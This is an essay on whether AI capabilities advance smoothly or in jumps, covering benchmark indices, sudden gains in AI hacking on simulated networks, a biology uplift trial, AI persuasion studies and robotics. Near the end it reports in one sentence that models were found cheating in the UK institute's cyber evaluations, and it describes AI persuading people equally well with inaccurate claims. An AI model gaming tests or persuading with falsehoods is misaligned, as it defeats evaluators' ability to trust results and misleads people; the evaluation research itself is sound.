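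Later work again found thresholds on some tests. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even with smoother scoring. But even a real threshold can be predictable. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a particular task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models. From the pattern, they could predict when it would appear in models without the extra training that used up to four times as much computing power.

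This evidence concerns the size or quality of models, while takeoff concerns how quickly AI improves over time. A sharp threshold in model size produces a sudden change in the world only if developers cross it quickly. The dispute weakens the case for treating a steep rise in benchmark scores as a leap in underlying ability, but it doesn't show that underlying ability always grows smoothly.

### The acceleration of 2024

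The index has departed from its trend at least once. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores between late 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. Epoch describes this as an acceleration of about 90%, or 1.9-fold, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break ends on 19 August.

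The mismatch may come from the method, which requires the two lines to meet and so can't represent a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a second analysis, which compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. The best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. On Epoch's data of September 2026, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the others gained about 6. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, so a method that makes them meet would probably put the break months before the first reasoning model.

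GPT-4.5's score also supports the explanation. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 without this kind of reasoning, and it scored 137.6, only a point above o1-mini, released five months earlier, and five points below o1, released in December 2024.

Even so, Epoch can't separate the effect of written reasoning from that of two other changes in the same few months. Companies used more computing power for each answer and more *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for getting things right. The acceleration also appeared in a mathematics index and in METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete half the time. It didn't appear in WeirdML, though WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress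 on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Whether the tests changed instead

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that the acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. From 2024, people created many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Adding these benchmarks could have tilted the index towards the strengths of the newest models. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

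Epoch's formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so it can correct for tests on which scores rise more steeply. But the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted, and Lewis doubts that they do. Without that assumption, the index can still rank models, but it can't be used to determine whether one gap between models is twice as large as another. Claims about acceleration depend on such comparisons.

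Lewis thinks METR's time horizon may have the same problem, so it may not be the independent confirmation it appears to be. METR combined a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the acceleration begins roughly where models finish the short tasks and move on to the longer ones. A longer task resembles a chain of short ones, so its success rate should rise more steeply even if nothing else changes.

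Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML is a single test that didn't change, so its steady trend fits his account, but the trend also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that companies hadn't trained their models for that kind of task. Someone could test his account by recalculating the index with only the benchmarks that existed before reasoning models. That would require enough old benchmarks that are still difficult for the new models, and Epoch AI reports that most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years.

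### What a change of slope is worth

Even if the acceleration was real, the initial step of 4.7 points equalled about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6.4 points a year. That is much smaller than the leads of five to ten years in Go and protein folding, which were far less crowded fields. The neglect explanation predicts this pattern.

The change of slope mattered more than the step. After *t* years, the lead over the old trend is

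$$D(t) \approx 0.7 + \left(\frac{14.2}{6.4} - 1\right)t \approx 0.7 + 1.2t$$

which comes to about three years by September 2026. Anyone who had extended the old line in September 2024 would have expected an index of about 145 two years later, some 20 points too low. AI Impacts' bar of ten years wouldn't register the change until about 2032.

Christiano has said that a sudden change of speed is compatible with his view, so this one is at most weak evidence against it. It is closer to the kink that Shulman said would change his mind, but it doesn't meet his test, which was a discovery that one group made without relying on more computing power. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released one that scored higher than o1-preview and o1-mini. Reinforcement learning was also using much more computing power.

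The faster rate may not last. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which allows rapid growth for a while. He also says the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were likely to have helped researchers much. If so, the feedback loop can't have caused it.

On balance, the 2024 break gives little support to either side. Both views allow for a moderate step and a faster trend, and neither side had said in advance how likely such a change was.

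### What a smooth curve can hide

The index is poorly suited to detecting catch-up jumps. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low score. AlphaFold would not have moved the index at all, since Epoch requires results on at least four of its benchmarks. A smooth index is therefore evidence that general models have improved steadily on the kinds of test it contains, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump in a single field.

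Smooth progress on a single benchmark can be misleading too. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that researchers often stop improving a result once they have beaten the record. His example is batch normalisation, a major advance that made neural networks easier to train. Removing it would badly harm the image-recognition models that came later, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. A small improvement was enough to claim the record, and others could make the remaining gains in later papers.

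If researchers often stop improving a method once it beats the record, good ideas produce larger jumps than published records suggest. Averages over many small contributions would still be smooth, as Shulman argued, but part of that smoothness would come from how researchers choose to publish. A company racing towards a valuable goal has less reason to stop at the record. DeepMind, for example, kept improving its Go programs long after they had passed every rival.

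Greenblatt allows for exceptions where beating the record by a wide margin is easy. One person who replied to his post agreed that the incentives he describes add points to the curve, but saw no reason they would make a jump just before AGI more or less likely. His argument therefore weakens one piece of evidence for gradual progress but provides no evidence for abrupt progress.

Companies can also hide a jump by choosing which models to release. In November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, where it had access to results from unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't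 the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a great deal of uncertainty (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

The shape of the curve depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that looking only at Anthropic's public models could suggest a single step at its Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks that reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are included, and that the trend itself has steepened.

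Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals. On Epoch's public index, Anthropic held the record in early 2024, when METR's comparison period begins. By the end of September 2025 its best model was three points behind GPT-5, and in June 2026 it regained the record with Claude Fable 5. A company that falls behind and then catches up will show slow progress followed by fast progress even if the frontier advances steadily, as Epoch's trend for released models did over those months. METR warned that the earlier rate might have been unusually low and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The unreleased models could show whether the frontier has sped up as well, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

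## Sudden gains in dangerous capabilities without a fast takeoff

AI can suddenly get much better at one dangerous skill while its general abilities improve at their usual rate. Something like this happened with hacking in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, averaged 16 steps. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and was the first to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

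A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would have had all three successes about one time in ten. The number of steps completed and the results of other tests are stronger evidence of a real gain. For example, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

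AISI also estimates how long a cyber task, timed by how long it would take a human expert, the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

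AISI was right to be cautious, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI couldn't tell how much further the model's ability extended. The earlier acceleration is better established. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, a separate group, also found that progress had sped up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

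In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the two Astra models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

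AISI has become less cautious about the trend. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. But success on one new test isn't enough to estimate a new doubling time, and the test network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

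### Catch-up, threshold or general progress

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also objected that METR's best-known graph of task lengths requires only 50% success. That objection doesn't apply to AISI's cyber estimates, which require 80%.

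Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A seven-month gain is far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's ten years, but cyber ability was already improving very quickly. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, seven months of progress multiplies the length of task a model can handle by about 2.8. If Marcus and Epoch are both right, Mythos Preview was close to trend in general capability and well ahead of it in cyber. Marcus meant his point to reassure people, but it also implies that anyone watching only the general index would have missed the leap in hacking.

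Cyber does not look like a lagging domain that caught up, because it was already improving quickly before Mythos Preview. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. Before Mythos Preview, AISI's doubling time for cyber was also close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results on software engineering. A neglected field should have improved much more slowly. Cyber could still have started from a lower level than other software work while improving at the same pace, so the similar rates don't rule out some catching up.

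A threshold explains part of the result better. Mythos Preview completed only 38% more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, but it completed three full attacks and Opus 4.6 completed none. This can happen with any long chain of steps when success means finishing all of them. A threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch also found a big jump on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit.

General progress in software skills probably accounts for most of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar results on The Last Ones within weeks of each other. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. The first version of Mythos Preview performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and only the later version was clearly better. If Anthropic had found a special method for hacking, OpenAI would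 have been less likely to get similar results so soon.

GPT-6 Astra fits the same pattern. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges the company tested it on, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also made a large leap on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle games, so its gains weren't confined to hacking.

None of this explains why cyber moved ahead of the general index. Marcus suggests that the techniques behind Mythos work best where a computer can formally check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Many hacking exercises have that property because an attempt either works or fails. If companies took training methods that had succeeded in mathematics and applied them to hacking, part of the gain would be a catch-up jump after all. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how the companies trained their models.

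Epoch found a clear leap in exploiting known software weaknesses, but no clear leap in finding new ones. Reports of serious weaknesses from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, and raised four false alarms.

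### Novices in a biology laboratory

General models have also become much better at answering biology questions, and some outperform experts on written tests. This has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

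Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain the gap. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

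With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected AI to make people 2.25 times as likely to complete the core sequence, which is just inside the trial's interval for that sequence, 0.69 to 2.35. So the forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much AI would help.

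AISI's finding about a different skill, planning, was more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. Writing a plan is closer to what language models do well than carrying it out by hand is. An AI agent can attack a computer network entirely by typing commands, so better models make it more dangerous straight away. In a laboratory, an untrained person still has to handle the equipment and recognise when the AI is wrong.

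Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their result is weak evidence about late-2026 models. But it shows that a high score on a biology benchmark can come well before a comparable gain in the laboratory.

### Persuasion at machine speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured a third potentially dangerous skill, persuasion. The researchers, from AISI, Oxford and other universities, collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. Some participants talked to an AI, and others talked to ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers or elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

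AI moved opinions by 12.9 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by about 7p.

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

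This suggests how AI could pass human experts at persuasion without a jump in its underlying ability. Chatbots have always written faster than people, but early ones were no more persuasive. Once an AI's arguments are about as good as an expert's, its speed puts it ahead. The study mainly compared AI with people rather than with earlier AI, so it doesn't show how quickly AI became this persuasive.

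AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. Anyone trying to change opinions lastingly would have to keep reaching the same people, which is harder than persuading a paid participant in one conversation.

### Thresholds and warning time

AI companies tie some of their precautions to thresholds for particular dangers. A model that crosses a cyber threshold needs stronger safeguards whether or not its other abilities are on trend. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of new test results.

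A local jump uses up time that people were counting on to prepare. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of length *H*, the trend has reached length *h*, and the length doubles every *T* months. If the next model arrives *j* months ahead of the trend, the remaining warning is

$$W = T \log_2\frac{H}{h} - j$$

For illustration, suppose the dangerous length is eight times the current one, or three doublings away, and that safeguards take a year to build.

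| Doubling time | Jump ahead of trend | Warning | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | none | 24 months | ready a year early |
| 4.7 months | none | 14 months | ready two months early |
| 4.7 months | 7 months | 7 months | five months late |

In this example, the faster trend shortens the warning time by ten months, and the jump shortens it by another seven. Both can happen without AI improving itself.

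In practice, AISI has had too little warning. It spent five months building the network that the Astra models solved, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said its chief executive, Henry de Zoete. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says AISI raised its cyber forecasts throughout the year and progress still exceeded them.

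Defenders also have to prepare for models that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that these models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap stays the same, a downloadable model would match it between January and April 2027.

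Preparing for local jumps therefore means acting before anyone has confirmed that a model is dangerous. Companies can set a warning level well below each threshold and have the next safeguards ready when a model reaches that warning level. They also need to test models between releases, because Mythos Preview improved substantially from one version to the next. Organisations that might be attacked can fix weaknesses within hours, take old systems offline and practise recovering from an intrusion, as Haigh advises. These steps are worth taking even if AISI's next forecast is too high.

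### Why a leap in hacking says little about takeoff

A sudden gain in AI hacking ability is dangerous whether or not a fast takeoff follows, but it is weak evidence that one will. A seven-month lead with a rival close behind is small enough to fit Christiano's view of crowded fields, and a sharp gain at a threshold fits Yudkowsky's view. The events in April should therefore barely change how likely anyone thinks each view is to be right.

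Being able to break into a simulated network or win a political argument doesn't speed up AI research, so neither ability strengthens the feedback loop. Both could still do serious harm while world output grew at its usual rate.

But the December result involved some skills that AI researchers also need. AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier tests. If these skills carry over to AI research, the feedback loop may be getting stronger. Finding out requires measuring AI's contribution to that research directly. Hacking results are a poor substitute because a network attack has a clear goal and quick feedback, while a researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking.

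### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Catch-up, a threshold and general progress can all produce the same leap on a single test, but they should produce different results across several measurements repeated over time.

| What to compare | If cyber was catching up | If models crossed a threshold | If progress was general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks and other software tasks of equal length | Models start out much worse at cyber, then close the gap | Models show no special weakness in cyber beforehand | Models improve at both together |
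| Single steps and complete attacks | Both jump | Steps improve steadily and complete attacks jump | Steps improve in line with general ability |
| Later models | Cyber slows to the general rate after the gap closes | Longer attacks become possible at dates that step reliability predicts | Cyber keeps rising with general ability at every company |

The evidence from April suggests that more than one explanation could be right. To tell how much each contributed, testers would need to keep some tasks unchanged for years and give old and new models the same computing limit. They should also repeat the tests at several limits, because AISI has found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve. They should also read the records of each run, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

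Testers would also need many more attempts. If one version of a model has a true 30% chance of finishing an attack and the next has a 60% chance, testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten attempts per version, they would usually miss it.

For biology, the most useful step would be to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with newer models and more participants. The original had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. Repeating a larger trial with each generation of models could show whether the help models give in the laboratory is rising gradually or has suddenly begun to catch up with their benchmark scores.

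## Robotics as the main domain still behind

The novices in the biology trial had expert advice from AI but still had to do the work by hand. Manual work is even harder for robots. Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes finish a network attack that would take a person 20 hours, while robots in late 2026 were still unreliable at household jobs lasting a few minutes.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight AI systems, five specialised robot models and three general AI agents, on robots in homes, offices, food courts and factories. In each of 5,699 comparisons, two systems attempted the same job under the same conditions, and the evaluators didn't know which was which. All eight struggled to complete jobs reliably. In a separate test of five jobs on a humanoid robot, none of the models completed any job, even after training on 100 demonstrations of each. On average, they got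 between 13.3% and 23.2% of the way through.

Robots do worse when the objects or surroundings are new to them. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares four models on jobs such as unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The models include π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, and ACT, an older method that learns each job from scratch. *X2Real* (2026) makes a similar comparison in simulation and includes its developers' own model, wall-oss-preview. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's Ai, Amin and colleagues give typical success rates for the company's newer model.

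| Model | Setting | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Real robot | 72% | 58% |
| ACT | Real robot | 48% | 5% |
| OpenVLA and RDT-1B | Real robot | about 13% | 6–7% |
| wall-oss-preview | Simulation | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| π0.7 | Real robots, company's own tests | often over 90% | 60–80% |

The rows cover different tasks, so they don't form a trend. Robots also often complete only part of a task. In *X2Real*, a model called DreamZero completed 4.85% of tasks in familiar conditions but scored 34 out of 100 for partial progress.

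### How a robot model turns images into movement

Most of these systems are *vision-language-action models*. Developers start with a foundation model that has learned from the web to connect pictures with words, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Each recording pairs the robot's camera and joint readings with the movements the operator chose. The model learns to predict those movements, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

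Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that cleans rooms in two stages. Given the instruction "clean the kitchen", it first writes itself a smaller task, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses a short sequence of movements. If *o* is what the cameras and joints register, ℓ the instruction, *s* the smaller task and *a* the movements, the model's probabilities are

$$\pi(a, s \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, s)\;\pi(s \mid o, \ell)$$

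Choosing *s* takes general knowledge about kitchens, which the model can partly learn from the web. Choosing *a* takes motor skill, but it depends only on the smaller task, so the model can learn it from other robots doing similar things elsewhere. A smaller network produces the movements by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps until they describe a plausible motion. The model sets target positions for the arms 50 times a second, and simple controllers move the motors towards them.

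Robotics has already borrowed a great deal from other areas of AI. Ai and colleagues built π0.7, a robotics model, on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They also adapted an image generator to draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which gives the robot a picture to aim for. Their training data include clumsy and failed attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, they prompt the model for the highest quality and no mistakes. Without the labels, adding poor demonstrations could make the model worse, but with the labels it kept improving as more data were added.

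### Why robots lag

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, emphasises the shortage of data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings of remote-controlled robots he knew of held about one year of data. If robot data grew by one year's worth each year, it would take about 100,000 years to catch up.

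Data collection will probably speed up. The total would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years if the amount collected annually doubled each year, or in about six years if it grew tenfold each year. Robots already at work can contribute data. Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Generalist, a start-up, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

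Robots may also need much less than 100,000 years of data. π0.5 could tidy unfamiliar homes after training that included only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of its examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web. But π0.5 is far less reliable than a person, so we can't infer from its success how much data would be enough.

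Two cheaper sources of data, simulation and online video, have disappointed so far. Goldberg explains that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but not for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but researchers can't yet recover precise 3D movements from it.

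Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, thinks humanoid robot developers are collecting the wrong data. *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it, and about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but companies such as Tesla and Figure were training their humanoids mainly on video, which doesn't record touch.

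Brooks argues that AI succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and which parts of the signal mattered. No one has comparable technology for recording and replaying touch. The hands are a problem too. Most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Brooks expects to wait more than ten years for the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity. (His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.)

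π0.7 is a partial answer to him. It uses cameras, joint positions and two-fingered grippers, with no sense of touch, and it can fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso. Some of these jobs are forgiving, though. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold a towel with a precision of one to three centimetres. Lighting a match is much less forgiving.

Failure also has worse consequences for robots than for software, and testing takes longer. One robot would need about 120 years to practise a three-minute job 21 million times, as AlphaZero did with its game, even if nobody had to stop and put the objects back. Nguyen and colleagues employed up to 30 full-time operators to run and reset their tests. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials at a time, although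 real-world tests remain the gold standard.

Small tests make progress hard to judge. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with extra training scored 82.5% on multi-step jobs with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.5% for a model without it. Each model had ten attempts per job. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### What an imported method could fix at once

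Some of these obstacles could disappear quickly if somebody brought in the right method, but others require new equipment.

| Obstacle | Could an imported method remove it quickly? |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar words and objects | Yes, and foundation models have partly done so |
| Too few recordings of movement | Possibly, with a method that learns from ordinary video or from far fewer examples |
| Slow testing | Possibly, if simulated contact became accurate |
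| No sense of touch | No, because people must first build sensors and record data |
| Weak or fragile hands | No, because engineers must design and manufacture better ones |
| Costly failures | Only by making failures rarer |

*VLA^2* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an example of a quick fix. It adds other software around OpenVLA, an approach borrowed from AI agents, to help OpenVLA handle unfamiliar objects. On the hardest part of the paper's own benchmark, OpenVLA's success rate improved by 44.2%, and it did no worse on familiar tasks.

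If robots fail because their hands are poor, robotics is difficult rather than lagging, and methods from other AI domains will not produce a sudden gain. One way to test this is to have a person control the same robot. If the person does much better than the model, the hardware is good enough that better software could produce a sudden gain.

The result of that comparison depends on the robot. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that they had never used for that job. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, which had no laundry recordings from those arms, succeeded 80% of the time. The operators would probably improve with practice, but at first the software had little gap to close on this job. On the humanoid in the RoboColosseum tests, human operators had recorded 100 demonstrations of each job,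 while no model completed any of the jobs even once. The robot's body could do the work, so the software, its training data or both held it back. A sudden gain is possible there, though nobody knows whether an existing method would deliver it.

### The strongest signs of catch-up

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that it had not seen in training. It put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in drawers. Many of these jobs took two to five minutes. They also trained versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of examples each time. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes.

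Removing parts of π0.5's training data showed where its improvement came from. Removing recordings from other kinds of robots made the model clearly worse. Removing web data made no significant difference to the household jobs, but made the model worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of objects. The model had thus learned some of what it knew about objects from the web, and much of what it knew about how to move from other robots.

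A year later, π0.7 could do short jobs for which its developers had deliberately collected no data, such as scooping rice into a cooker. A person could also talk it through longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The developers then used those spoken instructions to train the model's planning stage, after which the robot could do such jobs alone about as well as with a person guiding it.

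Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model, *π0.7* (2026), describes "a step-change in generalization", but the detailed results are more mixed. The previous model, π0.6, also did well at several tasks transferred from one robot to another, and π0.7 did much better mainly where the two robots differed most. Ai and colleagues add that their data contain so many scenes and behaviours that they can't always say which tasks are truly new.

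Other companies report progress too. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics on its Gemini model in the same general way, and said in March 2025 that the new model more than doubled the scores of comparable models on tests of generalisation. Generalist reported that its models' errors in predicting movements fell smoothly and predictably as it added training data. If that holds, it is the best evidence that robotics will improve as language models did. But a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete its task, and both companies ran their own tests.

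Independent evidence is less dramatic. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 612 blind comparisons of seven robot models at seven universities, a design that made it harder for any one laboratory to favour its own model. Some of the researchers had also worked on π0.5, so the project was not entirely independent. In the newer tests by Nguyen and colleagues, every model trained on the same demonstrations, and π0.5 was still the best on two of three kinds of robot arm about a year and a half after Physical Intelligence had published it.

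The rankings also varied greatly from one robot to another, with an agreement score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). A sudden gain on one kind of robot may therefore be only weak evidence of progress on others.

In those tests, general AI agents did about as well as the specialised robot models, without training for the particular jobs. Progress in general models may now carry over to robots without a separate breakthrough in robotics. But the specialised models often fail, so matching them is a modest achievement, and a catch-up jump would require the agents to do much better than them.

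### What each view predicts for robots

Robotics has become a good test of the neglect explanation because it is no longer neglected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that by February 2026 investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. The abstract of a talk by Goldberg (MIT, 2025) mentions several humanoid start-ups, each worth over $1 billion, that had appeared within a year. Physical Intelligence has also grown quickly. Its paper on π0.5 has 35 authors, and the one on π0.7, a year later, has 87.

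If neglect explains earlier jumps, robots should now improve in visible steps, with several groups close together. The evidence so far mostly fits. Physical Intelligence lists new results in November, December, February and March before π0.7 appeared in April 2026. A customer quoted by the company noticed a significant improvement with each model from π0 to π0.6, though a company will naturally choose to quote satisfied customers. Ideas also spread between groups, as *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) names two outside teams that improved on π0.5 by building on its design.

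Christiano's doubt that EfficientZero would prove crucial to robotics has also held up, since neither π0.5 nor π0.7 relies on its method of searching through imagined moves. This is very weak evidence for him, because almost no single paper would have proved crucial.

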